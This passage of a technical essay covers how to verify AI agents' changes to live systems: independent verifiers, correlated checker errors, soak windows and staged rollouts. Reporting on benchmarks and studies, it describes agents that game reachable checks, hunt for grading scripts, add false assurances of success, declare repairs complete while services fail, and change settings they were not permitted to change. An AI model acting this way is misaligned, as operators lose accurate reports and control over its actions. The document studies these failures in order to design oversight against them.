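The verifier needs a source separate from the agent for the list of things to check, as well as for the readings. It should take the list of 20 servers from the rollout plan. If it takes the list from the agent's report, it will skip any server the agent forgot. A log of the agent's requests is also not enough, because requests can fail. In Khan and Kumar K S's sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded, and a monitor that recorded each change when it was requested would have shown all 40 as applied.

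The verifier and the agent should have separate credentials. The verifier's account should have no write access, so that it can't repair a fault and then approve its own repair. The agent should have no access to the verifier's account, code, thresholds or records. Agents sometimes game checks they can reach, by changing the test, optimizing for what it measures or producing evidence that satisfies it. Some agents in InfraBench, for example, searched for the grading scripts. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in training, where a model that simulated tool outputs learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions got no more accurate.

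Spotify hides how its checks work from the agent to keep the agent's task simple. The agent can request verification and read the error messages, but it doesn't know which tests will run. This also makes the checks harder to game, though an agent that can retry can learn something from each error. A cautious operator could let the agent use one set of checks while working and keep another set for acceptance.

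Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google separates the agent's reasoning from the power to act. An agent named AI Operator investigates an alert and proposes a remedy, but it can't run the commands itself. It sends the proposal to a second system, Actus, which turns it into a concrete plan and does the following:

1. It simulates the change with a dry run, confirms that the change addresses an open incident and looks for other actions in progress.
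2. If the risk is high or the system looks abnormal, it sends the plan to a person for approval, even if the agent normally has permission to act alone.
3. After the change, it queries the infrastructure repeatedly to find out whether the remedy worked.

Agents at Google have their own identities, separate from their developers', and receive only the access they need, when they need it. Engineers can also stop all agent actions in progress at once. Actus applies fixed rules, so a model can't get past them by being more persuasive. Actus is independent of the agent, but it both executes changes and checks their results, so a fault in it could affect both. An operator worried about such a fault would want another check from outside Actus. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many bad changes this arrangement has stopped.

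A verifier also needs a rule for missing evidence. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which agents can propose that a task is complete, but only a read-only verifier can accept the claim. If the evidence is weak, out of date or ambiguous, or if someone skipped the check, the claim stays blocked, which engineers call failing closed. In the running example, the change would remain provisional if 19 servers reported a limit of 80 and the last one didn't answer.

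A verifier that fails closed also holds up good changes. Nguyen and Tran's system had a second checker that only gave advice, and just 2 of the 518 blocks it would have made were correct. The main verifier approved 1,791 of 1,800 claims, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, since most of the events were synthetic and only 17 came from production. The study shows that such a gate can be built and audited, but not how many failures it would catch.

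Separate context means the verifier starts from the original request and the observed state, without the agent's explanation of why the change should work. Spotify's judge gets the user's request and the list of changed lines. In Google's version for writing software, the agent that writes the code must be isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result, so that a misunderstanding doesn't pass from one to the other. The verifier can still use the agent's message to decide where to look, as in VeriCUA.

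### When both checkers miss the same fault

The last requirement, different causes of failure, is the hardest to meet. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of bad changes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both miss, which for equal miss rates becomes:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same changes. If each checker misses p = 10% of bad changes and their errors are unrelated, both miss 1% of bad changes. If ρ = 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

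When the first checker misses a bad change, the second catches it 90% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 45% of the time if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5.

| Each checker misses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5% |

Accuracy matters as well as independence. In the table, halving the correlation lowers the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 3.3%, while halving both miss rates lowers it to 2.6%. An accurate verifier that shares some weaknesses with the agent can be better than a poor one that shares none.

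Programmers who work separately can still have trouble with the same difficult inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separate teams would produce unrelated errors, as engineers had hoped. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions failed very rarely, but several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

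Language models share even more, since they learn from overlapping data by similar methods. The 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more in their errors. This suggests that better models won't make AI reviewers more independent, though they do make fewer errors.

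Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

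n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, which makes the task unusually hard to score, but Kohli also found about two effective votes in a different test of judging answers.

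Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families on whether they accepted or rejected statements of fact and other claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with a second method it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An operator who wants two models to check each other therefore learns more by testing that pair than by checking whether different companies made them.

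All of these studies of language models use questions or short texts, so their correlations may not apply to changes on live systems, but they make it unsafe to assume ρ = 0. Using different kinds of check is a better way to get different failures. A program that reads the limit from each server can have a bug, but a plausible explanation won't change its result. Measured timeouts provide evidence from another source.

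A program and a model can still fail together if they rely on the same wrong fact. For example, an outdated operations manual might say the database accepts 20,000 connections when the real maximum is 12,000. An agent that relies on the manual could plan for 200 servers with 80 connections each, a total of 16,000. An AI reviewer that reads the same manual would approve the plan, and so would a program whose author copied 20,000 into the code. Querying the database for its actual maximum would expose the error before the last stage, and counting refused connections would expose it once traffic was heavy enough.

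### How to measure a verifier

A verifier can produce sensible-looking verdicts for months without anybody knowing how good it is. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose measuring its agreement with a trusted reference. They studied a platform that changes its own AI agents, for example by rewriting their instructions, but the measure works for any verifier that passes or fails things. It uses four counts:

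- a: good results that the verifier passes
- b: bad results that it passes
- c: good results that it fails
- d: bad results that it fails

The strength σ is the Matthews correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of yes-or-no answers:

σ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

Perfect agreement gives a strength of 1, and Wang and Qi assign 0 to any verifier that always gives the same answer. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because if 95 of 100 changes are good, a verifier that approves everything is 95% accurate.

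Wang and Qi tested an AI judge on 80 τ²-bench runs, using a check of the final database as the main reference. The judge passed 30 of the 38 good runs and 4 of the 42 bad ones, for a σ of 0.70. Another verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had a similar σ of 0.67 but passed 21% of the bad runs, compared with the judge's 10%. For live systems, that difference matters more than the small gap in σ, because a wrong pass leaves a bad change in place, while a wrong failure usually delays a good one. Wang and Qi therefore suggest a separate limit on wrong passes.

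Showing that a verifier meets a strict limit on missed bad changes takes many different test cases. All four of the judge's wrong passes came from repeated runs of a single task, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and the true rate of wrong passes could be as high as about 37%. A verifier has to catch about 59 different bad changes without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no more than 5%. A verifier with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all 59 by chance only 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, of the time.

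Wang and Qi also found a failure in their own platform. Before training a model, the platform had an AI judge score the variety of the training examples from 0 to 1, with instructions to lower the score if most examples came from one task. In the setting the platform used, the judge returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the largest task supplied a third of the examples or most of them. Of 37 configurations, 9 gave the same score at every level of imbalance, and all 9 used the smallest of the three judge models. Everyone had assumed that the check worked because the software reported no error and always returned a score.

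Wang and Qi test for this by removing the information the verifier is supposed to use, running the verifier again and checking whether its scores change. Their judge's scores did not change, which showed that it was ignoring the imbalance. The test took 40 calls to the model. For the connection limit, an operator could take readings from a past change that caused failures, delete the failure rate and compare the verdicts with and without it. The test is simpler with a verifier that fails closed, because deleting the failure rate from a set of good readings should turn an approval into a refusal.

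A second test checks the settings the verifier depends on. Three settings the platform relied on did not work as intended. In one case, the company's own gateway dropped the required output format before passing the request to the model, and did not report the change. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Wang and Qi replaced the general request to penalize imbalance with a numerical limit, the judge gave the required low score in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 0 of 30 before.

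Some errors can be found without a trusted reference. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two checkers both accept both, they share an error. An operator could ask an AI verifier in one session whether the failure rate rose after the change, and in another whether it did not rise. This catches only contradictions. Two checkers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one will pass, so passing the test does not show that a verifier is good.

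### Which changes can run without a person

Wang and Qi use these measurements to derive a rule for changes that no person approves. Such a change may go ahead only if the verifier's measured strength is above a chosen minimum and the system keeps the old version, so that undoing the change needs no new approval. If either condition is missing or unmeasured, the platform does not act on its own, and it records why.

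Neither condition makes up for the other. A strong verifier still makes mistakes, and without the old version a mistake may be permanent. A weak verifier would keep letting bad changes in even if rollback were easy, and each one can do harm that rollback doesn't undo. Under this rule, an agent could raise the connection limit unattended if someone has tested the verifier, since the old value of 50 is on record. It could not delete a database unattended if there is no backup, however good the verifier is.

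The evidence for the first condition is fairly direct. When Wang and Qi restored a saved copy of an agent's instructions, the agent behaved as it had before, apart from normal variation between runs. When they hid the old instructions and had a model write a replacement, the outcomes differed measurably from the original in all three attempts. The evidence that a stronger verifier leads to better changes is weaker. This trend appeared on the airline tasks, but with 20 test tasks it could have been chance, and it didn't appear on the retail tasks. The only changes Wang and Qi tested from start to finish were edits to instructions, and they give no minimum verifier strength that would suit every platform.

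Wang and Qi also treat a verifier as unmeasured whenever its model, instructions or settings change, because the same judge worked in one configuration and returned a constant score in another. They recommend keeping a fixed set of labeled cases and rerunning the verifier on it after each such change. For a live system, these cases could be past changes whose outcomes are known, with enough bad ones to count how many the verifier misses.

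The rule sends everything else to a person, but Wang and Qi did not measure how many bad changes people would approve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that reviewers who face several times more code than before get tired and start approving it without proper review. A person who reads only the agent's summary also depends on the agent for evidence. Reviewers need to see the observed state as much as a program does, and an operator can test reviewers on the same labeled cases.

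## What happens during a soak window

During a soak window, the verifier repeats its state checks under ordinary traffic, after the agent has lost the ability to change anything.

### From the agent's last command to the verdict

Take the second stage of the rollout, in which 20 servers have the new limit of 80 connections, and suppose the operators have chosen a window of one hour. It runs like this:

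1. The agent stops and loses write access. When it reports that it has finished, or runs out of time, a tool outside its control ends its process and withdraws its credentials. The tool must also end anything the agent left running, because a background script that keeps resetting the limit would make a temporary setting look permanent.
2. The clock starts, once all 20 servers have restarted and reconnected to the database. Earlier readings would describe a system in transition.
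3. Real traffic continues. The 20 servers go on taking their usual 100 requests a second. Sending customers to other servers would protect them, but the verifier would then learn little about the new limit.
4. The checks repeat. Every minute, the verifier reads the limit in use, the failure rate, the timeouts and the number of open database connections.
5. The verifier tries to bring the fault back. It restarts one server or repeats whatever set off the original problem, early enough to watch the result for the rest of the hour.
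6. A verdict follows. The change moves to the next stage, or a rollback begins, or the change stays provisional because the evidence settles nothing.

Before a soak window starts, someone has to decide what would end it early and who may end it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, requires an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop. It also recommends recording the start and end times, the amount of traffic exposed to the change, the measurements, any alerts and the reason for any rollback.

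Starting a soak window too early can cause an outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an update to network gateways that run in redundant pairs. Restarted gateways reported a healthy status before they had recovered their configuration and routes, so the update moved on to their partners. Some customers then lost their connections because neither gateway in the pair was ready.

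The restart test is also risky because a restart empties a program's cache, its store of recent answers. In September 2026 Microsoft deployed an internal service in its Sweden Central region at a busy time of day, which cleared the service's caches. Two defects also made the service bypass its caches for most lookups. It sent those lookups to a second service, and traffic to that service rose to about 20 times the normal level. The second service ran out of network connections, and customers' requests began to fail 25 minutes after the deployment started. The restart test keeps this risk small by restarting only one of the 20 servers.

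Repeating the original trigger is harder in the running example because the trigger is heavy traffic. The operators can wait for the evening peak or send artificial requests. Artificial requests produce a result sooner, but on a live system they may cause the timeouts customers were complaining about.

### What restarts the clock and what happens when data are missing

The soak window should start over after any new change to what is being observed. If an engineer lowers the limit to 70 after 50 minutes, the first 50 minutes of readings come from a configuration that no longer exists. The same applies if somebody installs a new version of the order service on those servers. The verifier's own planned restart does not reset the window, because it is part of the test.

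A failed check shouldn't restart the soak window. If it did, a change that causes a burst of errors every few hours would eventually go an hour without errors and pass. The failure is evidence against the change and has to count in the verdict.

Time alone is a poor measure of exposure. AWS requires a minimum amount of data as well as a waiting time, for example at least 100 requests to a particular function. In the shop, 20 servers handle about 360,000 requests in an hour, but perhaps only five are refunds. If the operators care about refunds, the soak window should stay open until enough have arrived.

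A verifier that fails closed must also detect when readings stop arriving, because an alarm that receives no data may not go off. At Meta, a program called the Service Health Checker must clear every code and configuration change that enters production. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever writes a check can specify what happens when data are absent, and that Meta's catalog flags checks that lack such a rule. AWS's deployment system can roll a change back if the number of requests suddenly drops to zero.

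For the connection limit, a sensible rule would pause the soak timer during a short gap in the readings and resume it when they return. After a long gap, the change would stay provisional until somebody found out why the data had stopped. The new limit might be the cause, since an overloaded server can fail to report its own measurements.

### Incident-Arena

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that puts AI agents through a short version of this procedure. It has 20 repair tasks on three applications: a Slack-like chat system, a business management program and an online shop. Each task runs on a fresh Kubernetes cluster with artificial traffic and one or more planted faults, such as a connection pool that is too small. Fu and colleagues tested ten pairings of a model with a command-line tool, running each task three times at every available level of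 reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in all.

An agent has an hour to make a repair. When it declares the repair complete or the hour runs out, the test harness sends its process a stop signal, then two minutes later a signal it cannot ignore. A 180-second soak then begins at the start of the next full traffic cycle, so the agent can't choose an easy moment to be judged.

The verifier applies two groups of checks, both hidden from the agent. The first measures successful requests, delays and errors while traffic continues, using limits taken from the healthy system. The second restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, and confirms that the agent's settings are still in place, that protected data are intact and that the agent stayed within its permissions. A repair must pass both groups, and missing or malformed evidence counts as a failure. For each task, Fu and colleagues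 confirmed that a known correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

Most earlier benchmarks did not test whether repairs last. Fu and colleagues' comparison includes eight other benchmarks that let agents make repairs. They found that only one of these, InfraBench by Gao and colleagues, checks again after a wait or restart.

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59.0% of its trials across all levels of effort. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%, and Muse Spark 1.3 was last with 25.6%. More reasoning made little difference. Among the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled.

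Fu and colleagues sorted 1,948 failures by cause. A trial can appear in several rows of this table:

| Cause of failure | Trials |
|---|---|
| A planted fault, or damage from it, was still there | 809 |
| The change held at first, but not after a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
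| The agent never declared the work finished | 317 |

The counts are approximate. Another table in the paper lists 1,139 passes, which would leave 1,861 failures instead of 1,948.

In 782 trials, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not last. These trials are the clearest evidence for testing a change after the agent stops, although the rows overlap, so an immediate check would have rejected some of them for another reason. The 756 trials in which the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy support independent checking more than waiting, because a good check of live traffic could have shown the problem immediately.

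Twelve tasks had more than one planted fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, agents made only part of the necessary repair. Only 15 of these trials passed, but agents declared the work complete in 549 of the 595.

Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those still failed. About half of the failed trials (340) failed only the traffic checks. In some of these, the system was still clearing a backlog or restarting. More often, the fault had left duplicate records or a long queue that the agent had not cleaned up, and most of these systems did not return to normal within the 180 seconds. A correct repair that needs more time can therefore fail in a short window, so operators may want to let the system settle before timing starts.

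Another 329 of the 672 failed a safety check, often because the agent spoiled its own repair. In 145 trials, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it fixed the connection pool and then raised the limit past the permitted maximum, a mistake much like the one in the running example.

### Should the agent keep working?

Among trials with the complete fix, agents passed 69.6% of the time when they changed nothing afterward (638 trials) and 53.0% of the time when they made further changes (931 trials). This association may not be causal, since an agent may make more changes because it has noticed the system is still unhealthy. Some later changes may also have helped, for example by clearing a backlog.

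When Fu and colleagues compared agents on the same task, those that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that waited five minutes or more. This was true on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough trials, by an average of 20 percentage points, so harder tasks don't seem to fully explain the difference.

The finding supports taking away write access, but only indirectly. The agents made the harmful extra changes before they declared success, so revoking access at that point would have been too late. To prevent such changes, an operator could ask for one small change at a time and start a soak window after each. If the checks fail, the agent gets its access back and can use the failed check as evidence in its next attempt. This is slower, but it gives the agent fewer chances to spoil a working repair.

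An agent's own checks can also mislead it. In a separate stress test, Fu and colleagues altered one database task so that no repair could last, because an outside process that the agent could not reach restored the fault about once a second. They ran one agent configuration 17 times on this version and 17 times on the normal one. All 17 runs on the normal task repaired the fault and reported it correctly, but 11 of the 17 runs on the altered task also reported the fault resolved.

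All 11 had tried a test write to the database, which succeeded in the gap of up to a second before the fault returned. The agents reported what they had seen, but they had checked only during that gap. The verifier rejected all 11 because its window was long enough for the fault to return about 180 times. The test covered one configuration on one task, so it provides little evidence of how often agents make this mistake, but it shows how an agent can reach a wrong conclusion from an accurate check.

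Three minutes is also too short to reveal a memory leak that takes a day to fill a server, though Incident-Arena can show that a repair fails at the next restart or traffic cycle. Thirteen of its 20 tasks use the same chat system, and all the faults are planted, so its rates may not carry over to other live systems.

### Waiting times at AWS and Microsoft

AWS waits longest in the early stages of a rollout, when the fewest customers depend on the change and its engineers know least about it. AWS told NIST that a typical pipeline waits at least one hour after each change to a single machine, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. The first region gets few requests, which limits any harm, while the second gets enough that customers are likely to use every part of the new code.

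That account dates from 2020, but AWS's current guidance for customers, *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, still recommends the same kind of staged rollout. S3, Amazon's storage service, now uses fewer stages than it once did, according to a talk by two of its engineers (automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*). A change to S3's web servers goes first to one region, with the longest waits, and then to Amazon's largest region, which has the most varied traffic. Four more regions follow, and then all the others at once. A few years earlier, there were six or seven stages after the largest region instead of two, and the engineers credit better testing before deployment for the reduction.

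Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes a similar sequence for Azure, its cloud service. Changes go first to special regions that include some invited outside customers, then to a pilot phase with more varied hardware, and then gradually to everyone else. Central policy sets the minimum waits, so a developer who feels sure of a change can't shorten them. Microsoft waits to expose the change to the full range of load, which shifts as office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening.

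The wait also depends on what is changing. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) gives figures for the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports the practice of Vercel, which hosts websites.

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| AWS, typical change | 1 hour, then 12 hours, then 2 to 4 hours per group; 4 to 5 business days in total |
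| Azure Front Door, its own software | 2 to 3 weeks in total |
| Azure Front Door, security data | More than 12 hours |
| Azure Front Door, customers' settings, before November 2025 | 5 to 10 minutes in total |
| Azure Front Door, customers' settings, in December 2025 | About 45 minutes in total |
| Vercel, gradual release | 6 hours each at 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users |

Both of Azure Front Door's outages in October 2025 came from customers' settings, the category of change with the shortest soak window. This matters for AI agents because much of their work is changing settings.

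In the outage of October 29, a faulty configuration passed the health check at every stage, even though each check also rechecked the previous stage. The servers had loaded the configuration and reported success. A background cleanup task later hit a defect and crashed them, but by then the configuration had reached servers worldwide. The rollout had also replaced the "last known good" snapshot with the faulty configuration, because the system treated a completed rollout as proof that the configuration was safe. The system had accepted the change before the soak was over. It should keep the old snapshot until the soak window ends.

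Microsoft added stages and longer waits, which raised the total time to about 45 minutes. It also made the servers finish all processing before they report success, so a configuration fault of this kind shows up within ten seconds at each stage. Making a fault appear sooner can be better than waiting longer for it. Microsoft later expected to cut the total to about 15 minutes by the end of April 2026.

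### Faults that appear only at scale

No amount of waiting at the early stages would reveal the fault in the agent's change, which is that the connection limits can add up to more than the database's 12,000. With n servers changed, the total is:

10,000 + 30n

The total passes 12,000 at 67 servers, which falls between the second stage and the third.

Traffic determines when the database runs out of connections. Suppose each server needs 30 connections when traffic is low and 75 at the peak, but a server with the old limit can open only 50.

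| Servers changed | Sum of limits | Connections needed, quiet | Connections needed, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,060 | 6,000 | 10,050 |
| 20 | 10,600 | 6,000 | 10,500 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 6,000 | 12,500 |
| 200 | 16,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

At 2 and 20 servers, the change looks like a success even at the peak. Timeouts fall on the changed servers, and the database stays below its connection limit. At 100 servers, the change also passes a one-hour soak window in the morning. But in the evening, the servers try to open 12,500 connections, and the database refuses 500 of them.

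With a milder peak, the fault could go unnoticed for even longer. If each server needed 65 connections, the third stage would use 11,500 and pass, while the fourth would need 13,000 and fail. So the third and fourth stages each need a soak window that includes the peak.

Comparing changed and unchanged servers may not help, because all 200 servers in the shop share one database. Once it is full, it can refuse a connection to any of them, so failures may rise in both groups and the difference may stay small. KL and colleagues prefer such comparisons for many slow or traffic-dependent faults, because both groups experience the same daily ups and downs. Here, a fixed limit on refused connections would catch the problem. Meta handles such faults by identifying the services that a changed service depends on, or that depend on it, and running their checks too.

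An outage at OpenAI involved both a fault that depended on cluster size and a delay before the fault became visible. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), its engineers installed a new monitoring service on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters on December 11, 2024. The service made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the cluster's central servers, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. A test on a smaller cluster the day before had shown no problem, but the central servers in most of the large clusters became overloaded.

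Programs in those clusters need the central servers to look up each other's addresses. They kept working for a while with saved addresses, which expired over the next 20 minutes. The rollout to all clusters took only 29 minutes, from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 and customers began to notice problems at 3:16, so most of the rollout had gone ahead while the saved addresses hid the damage. Monitoring during the rollout covered the health of services but not enough of the health of the clusters.

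A soak of more than 20 minutes would probably have exposed the fault, but only after a stage that included a large cluster. The fault did not appear during a day's wait on the small test cluster. This is a reason to include a large, busy part of the system early, as S3 does with its second region, although a bad change would then do more harm.

Another approach is to make each stage a complete small system. If the shop had ten databases, each with its own 20 servers and room for 1,200 connections, the operators could change all the servers of one database first. Those servers' limits would add up to 1,600, more than the database could hold, so the fault would appear at the first peak and affect only a tenth of customers. AWS can deploy to separate units like these, which it calls cells. With a single database, the only early warning comes from checking the sum of the limits across the whole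 plan before the rollout begins.

Other faults never appear in the measurements. According to paddo, in April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three changes and promised soak periods and gradual rollouts. But paddo points out that a six-hour soak with 5% of users won't reveal a problem whose only sign is complaints three weeks later.

### What waiting costs

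The most obvious drawback is delay, which affects customers when the change is a repair. If the shop used Vercel's six hours at each of its four stages, the new limit would take a full day to be accepted. For the first six hours, 99% of requests would still go to servers with the old limit, then 90% for the next six hours and 50% for the six after that. But an operator who skipped to the last stage to end the timeouts sooner would immediately raise the total to 16,000 connections.

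AWS shortens the waits for urgent changes such as security fixes, but these changes still go through every stage. Its most senior engineers must review each one, the team keeps other changes to a minimum, and people watch the deployment. Microsoft can send a change to all of Azure at once to close an extremely serious security hole. An operator who lets agents handle emergencies needs a similar exception, and someone other than the agent should decide when it applies. Otherwise an agent could skip the soak window by describing its change as urgent.

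A soak window also delays the changes queued behind it. If windows on the same service can't overlap and each lasts six hours, the service can accept at most four changes a day, and agents can produce them much faster. False alarms make the queue longer, because each one pauses or reverses a good deployment. Meta's program to improve its checks reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% over a year.

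When windows overlap, the verifier can't easily tell which change caused a problem. For example, failures might rise after the agent raises the connection limit while a colleague deploys new code to the same servers. But changes that are held back can pile up and go out together, so waiting isn't always safer. To keep each set of changes small, AWS starts the next set through the first stage as soon as the previous set has moved on.

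Microsoft's gateway outage shows both problems. A temporary restriction had paused updates to a group of network gateways. When it expired on September 30, 2026, many updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration from the same service. An earlier change had already made that service slower at handling such requests, and the combination overwhelmed it in regions across the world. Customers had trouble for almost six hours. Engineers needed more than three of those hours to connect the slowdown to the earlier change, and the trouble ended after they reversed it.

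## How long a soak window must be

The length of a soak window depends on the faults it has to catch. A change that breaks every request is visible in the first second of traffic, but faults that develop slowly take much longer to appear. Before the rollout starts, an operator can calculate the necessary wait for several common kinds of fault.

### Rare faults

Some faults occur at random. If a fault appears λ times an hour on average, and one occurrence doesn't make another more likely, the chance of seeing none in a window of T hours is:

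P(none) = e^(−λT)

Suppose the new connection limit makes the 20 changed servers lose an order about once every four hours, so λ = 0.25 per hour. A one-hour window would miss the fault 78% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, λT has to be about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. The window must therefore last about 12 hours, three times the average gap between lost orders.

The rate λ depends on traffic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study by Butler and Finelli, expresses it as the product of K, the number of inputs per unit of time, and p, the chance that any one input causes a failure. The chance of at least one failure by time t is then 1 − e^(−Ktp). For refunds, K is only about five an hour on the 20 servers. If the change breaks one refund in ten, the verifier has a 61% chance of seeing no broken refunds in an hour. For a 95%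 chance of seeing at least one, it needs about 30 refunds, which take six hours on 20 servers or 72 minutes on 100.

The same arithmetic bounds the failure rate after a window with no failures. If each of n trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Twenty servers handle 360,000 requests in an hour, so an hour without a lost order puts the rate below about 1 in 120,000. But the whole shop handles 86.4 million requests a day, so a rate just under that limit would still lose about 720 orders a day.

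The rule gives no limit when there are no trials. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a paper on staged releases for robots and other physical agents, includes a software test confirming that a new version is promoted even if it gets no traffic during its soak window. Requiring a minimum amount of data, as AWS does, would keep such a change provisional.

### A raised failure rate

Some of the shop's requests fail even when nothing is wrong, so a single failure is weak evidence of a problem. If the changed servers fail 0.2% of requests instead of the usual 0.1%, the verifier has to count failures until the difference is too large to be chance.

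Let B be the number of failures expected in the window at the normal rate. Without a fault, the count averages B, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of √B. With the fault, it averages 2B, with a standard deviation of √(2B). For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm level must be 1.645 standard deviations above B. For a 5% chance of a miss, it must be 1.645 standard deviations below 2B. Both hold when:

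B + 1.645√B = 2B − 1.645√(2B)

√B = 1.645(1 + √2) ≈ 3.97, so B ≈ 15.8

The window must therefore be long enough that about 16 failures would occur at the baseline rate, and the alarm should go off at 23 or more. This calculation treats the counts as normally distributed, which is only roughly true for such small numbers. Without that approximation, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% and the chance of a miss is about 4%.

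Each server normally fails one request every 200 seconds, which gives these windows:

| Servers changed | Window needed | Extra failures in the window | Extra failures in five more minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 minutes | 16 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.6 minutes | 16 | 30 |
| 100 | 32 seconds | 16 | 150 |
| 200 | 16 seconds | 16 | 300 |

The test requires about 16 extra failures to detect the fault at every stage, however fast they arrive, so a staged rollout helps only by limiting the failures that occur during delays. Measurements arrive late, someone may have to read the alarm, and the rollback itself takes time. If these delays add five minutes, customers suffer 3 more failures with 2 servers changed and 300 more with 200 changed. The gap is much wider for a setting that breaks every request, which would cause 600 failures a minute on 2 servers and 60,000 on 200.

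Smaller increases take far longer to detect. If the failure rate rises to r times its normal level, the calculation becomes:

√B = 1.645(1 + √r) / (r − 1)

Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% requires about 1,140 baseline failures, which takes a little over three hours on 20 servers and almost 32 hours on 2. So the operators have to decide what size of increase matters before they can choose a window. They also don't need to look for every increase at every stage. KL and colleagues explain that whoever writes a check at Meta can have it skip the smallest stages, which produce too little data to support a conclusion. The shop could look only for severe faults on 2 servers and check for slight increases at the larger stages.

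These figures assume that the operators know the normal failure rate. If that rate changes with the time of day, the verifier can compare the changed servers with unchanged ones over the same minutes. Chance then affects both counts, so with two groups of equal size the window has to be about 70% longer. The window needs little extra time in the early stages, when 180 or more unchanged servers give a steady baseline. At the last stage no unchanged servers remain, so the verifier has to rely on past measurements.

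The formulas also assume that failures are independent. On real systems, failures often come in bursts, for example when a brief network fault breaks 50 requests at once, and then the count varies by more than √B. Past data can show how much this matters. At Meta, a service's owner can replay a proposed check against 30 days of per-minute measurements that include both ordinary days and known incidents. If a 2.6-minute check would have raised dozens of alarms on ordinary days, it needs a longer window or a higher alarm level.

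### Faults that follow a schedule or build up slowly

Extra traffic doesn't help with a fault that appears only when a particular job runs. If the job runs once every P hours and the window of T hours starts at a random time, the chance that the window includes the job is:

P(caught) = T/P, for T no longer than P

A one-hour window that starts at a random time has about a 4% chance of including a daily job and a 0.6% chance of including a weekly one. But a team that always deploys at 10 a.m. and waits an hour will never catch a fault in a job that runs at 2 a.m. To cover a recurring job, operators have to make the window at least as long as the job's cycle, schedule the window to include the job, or run the job themselves during the soak.

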